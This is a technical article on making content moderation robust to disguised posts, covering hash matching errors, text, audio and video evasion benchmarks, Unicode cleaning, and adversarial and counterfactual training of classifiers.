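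Kazempourradi and colleagues measured false matches in their October 2026 benchmark. They transformed images in a range of ways and searched for the originals in a registry of up to 98,985 images. They set each method's threshold so that about one in ten million comparisons between unrelated images would match, a rate that a large service could accept, and then checked the threshold on images they had held back. The best method caught 75.5% of the transformed copies. Among the methods licensed for commercial use, which include PDQ, the best caught 65.0%. The share caught on a real platform would depend on which edits its users make.

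Some services add an invisible watermark to images to record where they came from. In the same benchmark, adding one pushed 62.0% of images past the match threshold of ISCC, a hash defined by an international standard. A platform that watermarks images before hashing them could therefore lose matches even when no user has altered anything.

### When innocent images match

The coin-toss formula assumes that pictures have nothing in common, but real pictures often share structure. The closest pair of supposedly different photographs in McKeown and Buchanan's sample had PDQ hashes only 10 bits apart, though they had removed only exact duplicates, so the pair may have been two versions of one photograph. They also found that adding the same black border to different photographs reduced the average distance between their hashes from 126 of 256 bits to 84 with Blockhash, another of the hashes.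 In the product catalogue that Kazempourradi and colleagues searched, most false matches came from near-copies. Pictures that look alike cause false matches far more often than chance does, and a platform can't estimate how often from the length of the hash.

In 2026, the safety system of Discord, a chat service, flagged harmless pictures of grids, including chessboards and inventory screens from the game Minecraft (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). One user said that a Minecraft screenshot had led to a permanent suspension for child sexual abuse material. Discord explained that it compares uploads with known harmful material and that similarity matching can produce false positives.

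Discord did not name the hash or publish its threshold, so it is uncertain why grids matched. A likely explanation is that a regular pattern leaves similar rows of light and dark squares when the image is shrunk, whatever the picture shows. McKeown and Buchanan cite earlier work that found that pHash, the method PDQ improves on, is weak on patterned images.

The bans had a separate cause. Gamereactor's *Discord unbans around 200 users affected by a bug* reports that a match should only pause the user's uploads until an employee has looked at the picture. *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行* (楊, 2026) describes two software faults that broke this procedure. One suspended the account immediately, and the other left it suspended after a reviewer had cleared it. About 8,200 users had been affected since May, and Discord restored all of their accounts.

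A more accurate hash would have exposed fewer people to the bug without fixing it, and fixing the bug does not stop the system from flagging grids that staff then review. The 8,200 figure is the number of accounts the bug affected. It does not give the matching system's false-flag rate, which would require knowing how many innocent images Discord scanned. An operator should track how many matches reviewers reject and how many accounts stay restricted after a reviewer has cleared them.

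### Classifying new images

A classifier can recognize content in a cropped or mirrored picture that no longer matches a stored hash, because it does not compare the picture with a particular original. Some of its weaknesses come from shrinking pictures to fit its input size. If a classifier accepts pictures 224 pixels wide, a hate symbol 200 pixels across in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 11 pixels. That may leave too little detail for the classifier to identify the symbol, even though a person can see it clearly in the original.

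Much research on altered images has concerned changes too small for people to notice. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues argued that platforms more commonly face drastic, visible changes that leave the subject recognisable. They simulated such changes on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested 33 existing models. They also trained models on some kinds of alteration and tested them on others to see whether resistance carries over.

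ImageNet consists of everyday subjects such as dog breeds, so a score on this benchmark does not measure how often a model misses violence or nudity. The models tested also date from 2023 or earlier. A moderation team can still use the design to test its current model on its own categories. Keeping some alterations out of training matters most, because testing a model only on the kinds it has already seen overstates how well it will handle new ones.

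### Text inside images

Screenshots and captioned images store words as pixels, which a text classifier cannot read directly. A common design first extracts the text and then classifies it. If extraction fails, the text classifier has no input, and an image classifier trained on objects and scenes may not flag the written message.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, built a test called OASIS from alterations that people had used on social media. They collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram, Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba. Three annotators identified 240 that were toxic and deliberately altered, and the researchers sorted the alterations into 21 kinds. Five change the characters, for example their font, colour or size. Seven change how the text is arranged, such as its direction or spacing. The other nine change the whole picture, for instance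 by blurring it, rotating it or scribbling over the words.

The researchers applied these alterations, one at a time, to pictures of toxic text and submitted the results to moderation products from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, using the versions available in March 2023. The five products had detected an average of 97.8% of 150 unaltered harmful images from the internet. OASIS reports an error-finding rate, the share of altered items that a product misses after catching the same text in its original form. For abusive text, this rate averaged 53% across the five products and 21 alterations.

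That average gives a rare alteration as much weight as a common one. Scribbling appeared in 46% of the 240 altered images but caused errors 21% of the time, while blurring appeared in 15% and caused errors 97% of the time. Weighting each alteration by how often people used it lowers the average to 41%. This figure is uncertain because the researchers collected images that were still online, so the sample probably contains too few of the alterations that platforms were already catching.

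The products also failed on different alterations. When the whole picture was tilted, four of them missed between 0% and 18% of the abusive text, and the fifth missed all of it. The four probably handled the tilt during preprocessing. If so, an operator could fix the fifth product's fault without retraining the classifier. Missing mirrored text is a less clear failure. The researchers note that people also find it hard to read and may have to flip the picture back first, so it only partly meets the definition of altered input.

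### Speech and other sound

Audio moderation also often depends on converting speech to text. The transcript omits tone of voice and sounds that are not words, either of which can make a recording abusive or sexual. Transcription errors can also cause a text classifier to score words that the speaker didn't say.

*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives 14 kinds of alteration from earlier research and from 2,000 altered clips on YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok. Five make basic changes to the signal, such as its speed, pitch or volume. Seven combine these changes into effects such as echo and distortion. The other two change how someone speaks, through sound-alike words or through pauses and repetition. The paper's test, MTAM, applies the alterations to harmful sentences read by a synthetic voice. Listeners rated a sample of the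 altered clips 4.91 out of 5 for toxicity, so the harmful meaning had survived.

MTAM uses the same error-finding rate as OASIS. The rate averaged 16.7% for Nextdata, 18.3% for AssemblyAI, 35.1% for Baidu, 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent across the alterations, and was as high as 100% for individual alterations. The products handled different languages and categories, so the averages are not a fair ranking.

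The error-finding rate also excludes clips that a product missed before any alteration. Tencent's product caught only 86 of 200 unaltered harmful clips, while AssemblyAI's caught 187. If each product also misses the altered versions of the clips it originally missed, the miss rate on altered clips would be about 79% for Tencent's and about 24% for AssemblyAI's. An operator who looks only at the error-finding rate would underestimate how much harmful audio gets through, especially with a product that misses many unaltered clips.

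Several of the alterations occur without any intent to avoid detection. Evening out loud and quiet passages, a routine step in audio production, caused errors in fewer than 10% of cases for every commercial product. Reverberation, which any bare room adds to a recording, caused errors in 3% to 92% of cases, depending on the product and the type of content. The sound-alike class includes changes of accent. A system that fails on a changed accent may also mistranscribe people who normally speak with that accent. Some of the resulting errors could be false flags on acceptable speech, which the error-finding rate does not count.

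### Gaps between video frames

Video moderation has the weaknesses of image and audio moderation, and it can also miss short scenes if it skips frames to save computation. If a system samples one frame every *s* seconds and a harmful scene lasts *d* seconds, the chance that at least one sampled frame falls within the scene is *d*/*s*, up to a maximum of 1.

Some systems take a fixed number of frames from every video, so the frames are further apart in longer videos. Sixteen frames from a two-minute video are about 8 seconds apart, and a 4-second scene has about an even chance of appearing in one of them. In a one-hour video, the frames are almost four minutes apart and the chance falls below 2%, which a more accurate image classifier would not change.

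Video models can also miss harmful content in the frames they sample. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, found that five video models usually failed to mention harmful content that viewers could plainly see, even when it was in every frame. The study measured omissions from written summaries, so its rates do not apply to moderation systems in which the model is asked directly whether a video breaks a rule. To check whether sampling caused a miss, a team can find the harmful frames by hand and submit them to the classifier. If it flags them, the sampling was at fault.

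Scores for matching known videos also depend on what is counted. One method, vPDQ, can hash one frame per second and score an upload by the share of its frames that match a known video. If a 10-second known clip appears in a 100-second compilation, that score is only 10%. Counting the share of the known clip that appears in the upload would give 100%. Neither measure helps if the user has cropped the picture, because the crop changes the hash of every frame.

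Sampling more frames narrows the gaps between them, but it requires more computation and produces more false flags. At one frame per second, a one-hour video yields 3,600 images instead of 16. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable frames, independently of one another, and a single flagged frame were enough to act on, the share of acceptable one-hour videos wrongly flagged would rise from 1.6% to 97%. The real increase would be smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors tend to occur together. An operator who samples more frames may still need to raise the threshold for flagging each one, or require several flagged frames before acting, which could miss a harmful scene only a second or two long.

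## Cleaning and converting the input before classification

Preprocessing can undo an alteration before the classifier receives the input, although some preprocessing, such as sampling too few frames, can hide a violation. Undoing alterations works best on text, because many of them change only the character codes and leave the words intact. A program can reverse these changes with fixed rules, using almost no computation and without retraining the classifier. The same rules can damage ordinary writing, especially in languages other than English, so developers have to choose them carefully and keep a copy of the original.

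### Four steps for cleaning text

Unicode is the standard that assigns each character a number, called a code point. Suppose someone posts "picnic today" with a circled "p", a Cyrillic letter in place of the first "c", an invisible character after that letter and two spaces before "today". In the table below, angle brackets mark the Cyrillic letter, a raised dot marks the invisible character and ␣ marks a space.

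| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Before cleaning | ⓟi⟨c⟩·nic␣␣today |
| Remove invisible characters | ⓟi⟨c⟩nic␣␣today |
| Map look-alike letters | ⓟicnic␣␣today |
| Apply Unicode normalisation | picnic␣␣today |
| Collapse spacing | picnic␣today |

Invisible characters have a code point but no shape on screen, so they can split a word into separate tokens without the reader noticing. Deleting them rejoins a word, such as "picnic", that they had split in two. The next step uses a table to replace letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble.

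Normalisation turns variant characters or formats into one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines how to do this for characters, so that equivalent texts end up with the same code points. The NFC form combines an "e" and a separate accent into the single character "é", which looks the same as the original pair. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces stylised variants, such as the circled "p", with the plain character. Neither form changes the Cyrillic letter, because look-alikes are different characters with no common normalised form (Moe and Roald, *Stringalign*, 2026).

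Collapsing reduces each run of spaces to one. It comes last because NFKC turns several special kinds of space into ordinary ones. It cannot repair "pic nic", where a single space splits the word. A rule that deleted such spaces would also turn "now here" into "nowhere".

The order of the middle steps matters for a few characters. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* compares NFKC with Unicode's official look-alike list. For example, the list maps "ſ", an old form of "s", to "f" because of its shape, while NFKC maps it to "s" because of its meaning, so the result depends on which step runs first.

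### How much cleaning restores

The most detailed measurements are of AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) altered both human and AI-written documents and ran nine detectors on them. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of unaltered human documents and kept it fixed. Invisible characters caused one detector to flag 98% of human documents, and cleaning the text brought that rate back to 1%.

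The table shows how many AI-written documents the detectors caught after cleaning, as a percentage of the number they caught before any alteration. The ranges cover all nine detectors on RAID, a large public collection of altered texts.

| Alteration | Short look-alike table | Official Unicode list | Short table, spacing collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 100 | 100–102 | 99–100 |
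| Look-alike letters | 86–104 | 80–105 | 86–103 |
| Extra spaces | 0–92 | 92–101 | 90–100 |
| Detectors with more false flags on unaltered text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Cleaning returned every detector to its original operating point on text with invisible characters, and nearly did so on text with look-alike letters. No cleaning step can replace another. For example, one detector caught nothing in text with extra spaces when those spaces were not collapsed.

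The short table has 47 entries, and the official list has 1,861 that map to basic Latin characters. On a second collection, DetectRL, the official list reversed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short table only 61.8%. But reversing more characters did not mean better detection. On RAID, where both reversed more than 99%, four detectors caught fewer AI texts with the official list than with the short table, and none improved by more than three percentage points. With the official list, four detectors also misclassified more human-written texts as AI-generated.

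The official list did this damage by changing text that nobody had altered. It rewrote 15.3% of unaltered RAID documents, compared with 2.8% for the short table, and could turn a look-alike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l". It was also a poor choice for this job because the standard that includes it, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), is meant for detecting possible security problems, such as a username that imitates another.

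The comparison also favours the short table because Shill and Nandi matched it to the substitutions in RAID. Its 61.8% on DetectRL better indicates what happens when users choose other characters. A moderation team would need to build its table from substitutions in its own missed posts and keep adding to it.

Part of this result applies directly to moderation. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents with invisible characters exactly, and a classifier that always gives the same text the same score will score each restored document the same as the original. The losses before cleaning apply less well, because many AI-text detectors measure how predictable the wording is across a whole document, whereas a toxicity score may depend on one word in a short post. Cleaning also doesn't correct the errors a moderation classifier makes on plainly written posts.

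*Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) tests moderation on informal sentences in English, Vietnamese and Korean and on versions of them in more standard spelling, such as "please" for "pls". OpenAI's moderation model changed its decision on 385 of 18,373 sentences, or 2.1%. Flags rose from 1,290 to 1,401, as 248 sentences gained a flag and 137 lost one. The study did not assess which decisions were correct. The sentences contained everyday informal spelling, so the small effect is weak evidence of what would happen with posts that someone has deliberately disguised.

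### Why the training text should stay raw

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested whether it helps to clean training examples in the same way as live posts. They trained an AI-text detector on raw or cleaned text, then gave each version raw or cleaned text to classify. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts that each combination caught at a false-flag rate of 1%.

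| Training text | Raw text at classification | Cleaned text at classification |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Cleaned | 79.5 | 94.5 |

Mady and colleagues found that cleaning text before classification helped both versions of the detector, but cleaning the training text removed useful examples. RAID contains the same articles in original and altered forms. In a sample, cleaning turned 35.4% of the rows into exact copies of others, and the researchers' software then deleted the copies. The detector trained on cleaned text therefore learned nothing about look-alike letters, invisible characters or unusual spacing. On raw text, it caught 11% of the AI texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible characters. The detector trained on raw text caught 86% and 74%, and cleaning the text before classification raised both figures to 97%.

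Three training runs of one configuration differed by as much as 10.7 percentage points, so the gaps of two or three points in the table are uncertain. The 15-point fall in the lower left is harder to attribute to chance, and it also appeared in a version of the detector with extra features.

The benefit came almost entirely from two of RAID's twelve kinds of alteration, look-alike characters and invisible characters. Cleaning left the results the same to four decimal places on two other collections that contained neither. How much a platform gains therefore depends on how many of its posts contain these characters, which it can estimate by running the cleaning program on a sample.

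### What cleaning can damage

Deleting invisible characters can break emoji. The black bird emoji, for example, consists of a bird, an invisible joiner and a black square, so deleting the joiner leaves a bird followed by a square. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) found that three programs for analysing text collections all split some emoji incorrectly. A person would count eight words and emoji in one of the paper's example sentences, but the programs counted nine or thirteen.

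Zero-width spaces mark possible word breaks in Thai, Khmer and other languages that put no visible space between words. The software described in *Institutional Books* (2026) removes them from the text of scanned books because text recognition inserts them inconsistently. Removing them could worsen tokenization in a moderation system that uses them to find word boundaries.

NFKC can change the meaning of text as well as its appearance. It turns 2⁵ into 25, and Di Cristofaro found that it would alter 31 emoji, including the trademark sign, which becomes the letters "TM". The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers. Developers who want NFKC's stronger normalization can apply it to a temporary copy for the classifier and keep the original for everything else.

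Rules designed for English can also merge unrelated words in other languages. Mady and colleagues' cleaning program removes accents, which would turn the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus) and could get a birthday message flagged as sexual. A look-alike table would turn the Russian "сор" (litter) into the English "cop". Applying the table only to words that mix alphabets would protect the Russian word but miss an English word spelt entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. Mady and colleagues tested only English and did not establish whether their method works for non-Latin scripts.

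Programs that rewrite informal spelling carry a similar risk. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* measured this risk in converting English text into pronunciations. Rewriting the spelling first with MoNoise cut the error rate on informal words from 29.8% to 18.0%, but raised it on standard words from 5.2% to 14.2%. At those rates, rewriting reduces the total error only if informal words make up more than about 43% of the text. Most posts probably contain a smaller share, so a builder should check what such a tool does to ordinary sentences before using it on every post.

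### Length limits and different tokenizers

Many classifiers accept a fixed number of tokens and discard the rest. The detector of Mady and colleagues accepts 512, so it would not process an insult at the end of a longer text. Altered text may reach the limit sooner because broken words produce more tokens. Text should therefore be cleaned before it is shortened to fit the limit.

A system can avoid discarding text by dividing it into overlapping pieces and scoring each one. If a piece has *w* tokens and shares *o* of them with the next, a text of *N* tokens, where *N* is larger than *w*, needs

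number of pieces = (*N* − *o*) / (*w* − *o*), rounded up.

A 1,200-token text can be split into three pieces of up to 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by 64 tokens. Any phrase of up to 64 tokens then appears whole in at least one piece. Classifying every piece takes more computation and, as with extra video frames, creates more chances for a false flag.

Shorter pieces may also need a different threshold. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, the detector Fast-DetectGPT caught 32% of AI texts, down from 72%. Another detector, RADAR, flagged 61% of human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. A moderation classifier may react differently, so the team has to test it on pieces of the length it will receive.

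How much text fits within the limit also depends on the tokenizer. A platform may screen text with a small safety model before a larger production model handles it, and the two may split the same text differently. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that token sequences from one safety classifier became on average 1.73 times as long in another's tokenizer. At that ratio, text that just fits a 512-token limit in the first classifier would need about 885 tokens in the second, which would receive only about 58% of the text if it had the same limit. The study used random sequences, so the difference would probably be smaller for ordinary writing.

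Token-based rules do not transfer between models either. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a method for finding warning signs in the probabilities a language model assigns to certain tokens. One token in the reference model can become several in another, while "danger" and "dangerous" can both become the same token, which is then counted twice. The method converts each token back into text, splits it again with the new model's tokenizer and reduces the weight of duplicates. For ordinary moderation, a simpler precaution is to clean the text once, give it to both models as text and leave enough room for the longer token sequence.

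### Errors from text recognition and transcription

Moe and Roald describe the usual measure of how accurately a system extracts words from an image or recording. It is an error rate based on the fewest changes that turn the correct text into the output:

error rate = (insertions + deletions + replacements) / length of the correct text.

The error rate of text recognition can be measured in characters or words. If text recognition turns "our picnic is today" into "our pienic is today", one of 19 characters and one of four words are wrong, so the character error rate is about 5% and the word error rate is 25%.

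Neither figure shows whether the error affects the decision. Dropping "not" from "I'm not going to hurt you" gives a word error rate of only 17% but turns a reassurance into a threat. A moderation team can instead measure how often the software preserves particular words, such as negations and slurs, which is one of the measures Moe and Roald recommend. They also point out that error rates depend on how the evaluator normalises the text and splits it into words, so figures from different suppliers may not be comparable.

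Informal speech can be difficult to transcribe even when the pronunciation is correct. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* used a speech synthesiser to read informal sentences from their correct pronunciations, then transcribed the audio with Whisper large-v3, an OpenAI speech recognition model released in 2023. The word error rate was 41% for 100 English sentences and 63% for 297 Vietnamese ones. The artificial voice probably caused many of these errors, so the figures do not predict performance on real recordings. A platform would have to measure its error rate on real recordings separately for each language it moderates.

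Text extracted from images or recordings needs the same cleaning as typed text, since recognition software can insert invisible characters. It also needs its own moderation check, even if the original file has passed one. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until a system has classified it again. The original image or recording should also stay available, because a reviewer cannot tell from a transcript alone whether the speaker left out a word such as "not" or the software missed it.

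### Comparing the raw and cleaned versions

A system can score both the raw and the cleaned text. In the simple classifier used earlier, an invisible character inside "fool" would lower the score of "What a fool" from 0.88 to 0.05, and cleaning would restore it. The difference between the two scores would suggest that the alteration was hiding an insult.

A cleaning mistake can also raise a post's score. The Spanish birthday message might score low in its raw form and high once "año" has become "ano". When the two scores differ widely, it is therefore better to send both versions to a stronger model or a person than to remove the post automatically.

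Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, built an AI-text detector that cleans the text and measures how far the result differs from the original, for example by counting changed characters and comparing vocabulary and meaning. The classifier receives these measurements along with the raw text. At a false-flag rate of 1%, it caught 91.2% of AI texts altered with a mixture of character changes, compared with 59.3% for a detector trained on altered examples without the measurements.

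The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The collection had only 1,087 human texts, and the researchers set aside 10% for testing, so the 1% false-flag rate depends on about one text. The training procedure they describe also altered only AI-written texts. If the new detector learned from the same data, it could have treated any large difference as a sign of AI. A moderation classifier trained on altered violations and unaltered acceptable posts could make the same mistake and flag people for unusual spelling or for mixing scripts, so its training data needs altered examples of acceptable posts too.

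Cleaning also changes ordinary text. Cleaning with even the short look-alike table changed 2.8% of the unaltered RAID documents, almost ten times the 0.29% of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues estimated to be hateful. If a platform sent every changed post to a reviewer, reviewers could therefore spend most of their time on harmless posts. Ignoring expected changes, such as those to emoji and accents, would reduce the number of posts sent for review.

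*RTD-Guard* (2026) describes a related signal for word substitutions. It finds words that look like replacements, neutralises them and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes sharply. Someone who knows that a system uses such comparisons can try to keep the difference small, and Sai Teja and colleagues say their own method still needs testing against such attempts.

### What cleaning cannot repair

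Cleaning has nothing to correct when the characters are standard. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, which cut the share of AI texts that the detector Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. Cleaning did not bring the documents closer to their originals, because the synonyms were ordinary words.

Coded words are just as hard to convert. A program can replace "unalived" with "killed" only after someone has added the term to a list, and a list does not help with ambiguous words such as "duck". The misspelling "folo" also passes through all four steps unchanged because each of its letters is valid on its own. Learned denoising, which trains a model to restore altered text, can sometimes recover such spellings from context.

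Implied meaning is beyond even a perfect spelling corrector. The insult about the busy keyboard comes out of cleaning exactly as it went in.

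## Training a classifier on altered examples

Cleaning leaves "folo" as it is, so the classifier has to learn what the word means. The most direct way to teach it is to add altered copies of some training examples. A developer copies the comment "What a fool", changes the copy to "What a folo", and trains the classifier on both, labelled as toxic. In the logistic regression example, the token "fol" would gain some weight as a sign of abuse, and the misspelt comment would score higher than 0.05.

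This method, called adversarial training, doesn't increase the computation needed for each decision, because the classifier stays the same size. But the developer has to guess which words people will alter and how. It can also make the classifier flag harmless text, since a fragment such as "fol" can occur in harmless words.

### The effect on unaltered text

In a 2019 study, Kurita and colleagues altered the training comments in the same ways as the test comments. BERT's recall on altered text rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for Wikipedia comments and from 0.34 to 0.45 for tweets, still well below the 0.91 and 0.72 it had reached on unaltered text. Classifiers that were more vulnerable before this training mostly remained so afterwards.

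The training also made BERT slightly worse on unaltered text. Its recall hardly changed, but its F1 score fell from 0.685 to 0.653 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.730 to 0.685 on tweets. Because F1 combines precision and recall, the precision can be worked out from the other two:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1).

By this formula, precision fell from about 55% to 51% on Wikipedia comments and from 74% to 64% on tweets, so the drawback was mostly extra false flags. One possible reason is that the researchers respelled only abuse-related words, which are more common in toxic comments, so BERT could have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of toxicity.

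The Korean collection KOTOX avoids this problem by pairing every altered toxic sentence with a neutral sentence altered in the same way. When Lee and colleagues trained XLM-R on these altered sentences, its F1 score on altered text was 89.6, compared with 53.7 after training on the originals. Its score on unaltered text was also slightly higher, at 96.3 compared with 95.1. Adding the original sentences to the training data made little difference. The test sentences were altered by the same rules as the training sentences, so the result shows that the trade-off is avoidable for known alterations, but not how the model handles new ones.

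In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) replaced words in Wikipedia comments and in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. They kept the versions that each classifier got wrong, then trained on one altered example for every three unaltered ones. They found a large loss on one dataset and none on another.

| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy on unaltered text before training (%) | Accuracy on unaltered text after training (%) | Accuracy on altered text after training (%) |
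|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia | 94.9 | 88.7 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 94.5 | 83.6 | 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 | 82.9 | 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 | 86.5 | 58.9 |

The Wikipedia losses are worse than they look because only 7.9% of those comments were toxic. A classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 92.1%, more than either classifier did after training. RoBERTa's error rate after training was 16.4%, and missed toxic comments can account for at most 7.9 percentage points of that. The rest must be false flags, so RoBERTa wrongly flagged at least 9% of acceptable comments. Before training, it wrongly flagged at most about 6%.

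Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried switching off the parts of each network that contributed most to errors on altered text. On Wikipedia comments, this raised BERT's accuracy on altered text from zero to 66% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered text by only 0.2 points. The method is a poor choice for moderation, however, because the researchers found that these parts mainly detect toxicity. At least 88% of the altered comments that had fooled BERT were acceptable ones it had wrongly flagged, and weakening toxicity detection corrects such errors. RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered text fell by 1.7 points when 10% of comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were.

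Another form of adversarial training changes the word vectors instead of the text. At each step, the software shifts the vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to give the right label. In the same study, this kept accuracy on unaltered text at or above its original level and raised accuracy on altered text to between 35% and 69%. Those are the best results from ten passes through the training data. RoBERTa's accuracy on altered Wikipedia comments was 69% after the first pass but fell to 12% after the second. A team using this method therefore has to test the classifier on altered text after every pass and keep the best version.

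### Learning to restore the original text

A model can also learn to undo alterations that no fixed rule covers. The developer alters ordinary text automatically and trains the model to predict the original words. Since the developer has the originals, nobody has to label the examples. The surrounding words help the model decide whether a word such as "duck" has been altered.

Kurita and colleagues built a model of this kind, the Contextual Denoising Autoencoder. They trained it on text from the web and online comments, with 70% of the words altered. The finished system passes the model's internal representation of each word to a classifier, along with ordinary word vectors, rather than rewriting the post. The method assumes that the developer knows the kinds of character change to expect, but it does not require a list of the words people will disguise.

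The denoising model helped mainly against character changes. When the classifier itself was not trained on altered examples, the denoising model's recall on Wikipedia comments with altered characters was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for BERT. When the researchers only added harmless text, its recall was lower than BERT's, at 0.81 compared with 0.88, because there were no damaged words to restore. Its precision on unaltered comments was about 54%, almost the same as BERT's. Training both models on altered examples and averaging their scores gave a recall of 0.80 on comments with both kinds of change, higher than either model alone.

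A language model can instead restore the altered sentence, which any existing classifier can then classify. Lee and colleagues trained three open models to do this in Korean and tested them on KOTOX and on 144 disguised reviews from travel and map sites. The scores, out of 100, measure character overlap between the restored text and the correct text.

| Model | KOTOX, before training | KOTOX, after training | Real reviews, before training | Real reviews, after training |
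|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 36.3 | 11.4 | 22.0 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 | 34.4 | 5.8 | 29.4 |
| Bllossom | 14.1 | 40.0 | 15.8 | 30.6 |

Training on artificial alterations helped with real ones, but the models remained far below the 82 that native speakers scored on KOTOX. Character overlap is also an indirect measure for moderation, because a poor restoration may still recover the one abusive word and a nearly perfect one may get it wrong. A team considering this method should measure how often restoration changes the classifier's decision and how many of those changes are correct. Restoration also requires running another model on each post, which takes more computation than fixed cleaning rules.

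### Counterfactual examples

Altered examples do not show a classifier which part of a post breaks the rules. If most toxic training comments about football mention a referee, the classifier can learn to treat the word "referee" as a sign of abuse. A counterfactual example changes only the offending words, or span, so that the label changes too. For example, "The referee is a fool" becomes "The referee is a doctor", and the label changes from toxic to acceptable. "Referee" appears in both sentences, so it cannot explain the change in label.

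Microsoft's Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Disarming Strategic Text*, automated the procedure in three steps:

1. Several language models mark the span that causes the violation, and the system uses the spans on which they agree.
2. A language model rewrites the span to comply with the written policy.
3. A model classifies the new text, and the system keeps it only if the label has changed.

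In tests on real advertisements and toxic comments, the method raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure much like average precision, by as much as 6.3 points. The best proportion of counterfactuals in the training data depended on the task, so a team has to try several proportions.

The procedure depends on language models being able to find the violation. If they all misread a coded word, they may mark the wrong span or none. The final check catches some bad rewrites, but it can repeat the mistake if the checking model also misreads the word. Writing the counterfactuals is also difficult. Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues, in *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*, explain that forcing the label to change can distort the rest of the meaning, whereas staying close to the original can leave some of the hatred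 in place. Their method rejects any rewrite below a minimum similarity to the original.

Counterfactuals have reduced false flags on unfamiliar text in a related task, detecting logical fallacies. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Navyansh Singh added 703 pairs of valid and fallacious arguments to a model's training data. The false-flag rate on 300 Reddit examples fell from 64% to 26.7%, while the F1 score on the original kind of data improved by only 0.4 points.

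Counterfactuals and altered examples therefore correct different faults. "The referee is a doctor" helps the classifier ignore "referee", but it doesn't help it recognize "folo". A team that sees both kinds of error needs to train on both kinds of example.

### Using a language model as the classifier

A platform does not have to train a large language model that takes the written policy as input, and such a model already recognizes many slang terms and respellings. The platform still needs to test its instructions. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o caught an average of 72.6% of altered toxic Chinese sentences with instructions in Chinese and 44.3% with instructions in English. All nine models in the study did better with Chinese instructions, although for one the difference was only half a point.

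If instructions alone are not enough, the platform can add examples to them or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples. Yang and colleagues compared both methods using GPT-4o-mini on text altered by splitting characters into their components, replacing words with the first letters of their pronunciation, and using emoji. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of toxic sentences caught.

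| Method | Split characters | Initial letters | Emoji | False-flag rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 59.0 | 50.5 | 73.5 | 2.7 |
| Instructions with ten examples per alteration | 87.1 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 98.1 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuning on 40 examples | 99.4 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 31.3 |

The fine-tuned classifier caught nearly all the unacceptable sentences but wrongly flagged almost a third of the acceptable ones. In one of these, the writer admired someone for running five kilometres a day and joked that their own leg would break. The acceptable sentences in this test were unaltered, so the classifier could wrongly flag an even larger share of acceptable posts with unusual spelling.

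The difference matters even more when violations are rare. Suppose that all toxic posts contain split characters and that 0.29% of posts are toxic, the share of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues estimated to be hateful. With instructions alone, about 6% of the model's flags would be correct. Adding examples to the instructions would raise recall from 59% to 87%, and about 6% of flags would still be correct. Fine-tuning on ten examples would reduce that share to less than 1%.

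Native speakers also checked whether GPT-4o-mini had interpreted the altered phrases correctly. It misread between 30% and 74% of them, depending on the method and the alteration. It often reached the right decision for the wrong reason, perhaps because the examples had made it more likely to flag any unusual text. Forty examples is a very small set, and a larger one with as many acceptable altered sentences as toxic ones might prevent this. A platform would also have to repeat the comparison on its current model.

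Reinforcement learning, which rewards a language model for correct decisions instead of giving it answers to copy, can require less training data than ordinary fine-tuning. Meta's researchers found it 10 to 100 times as data-efficient on three moderation tasks, according to PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos*. It doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the model on every post, so a platform may use the model only as a second stage.

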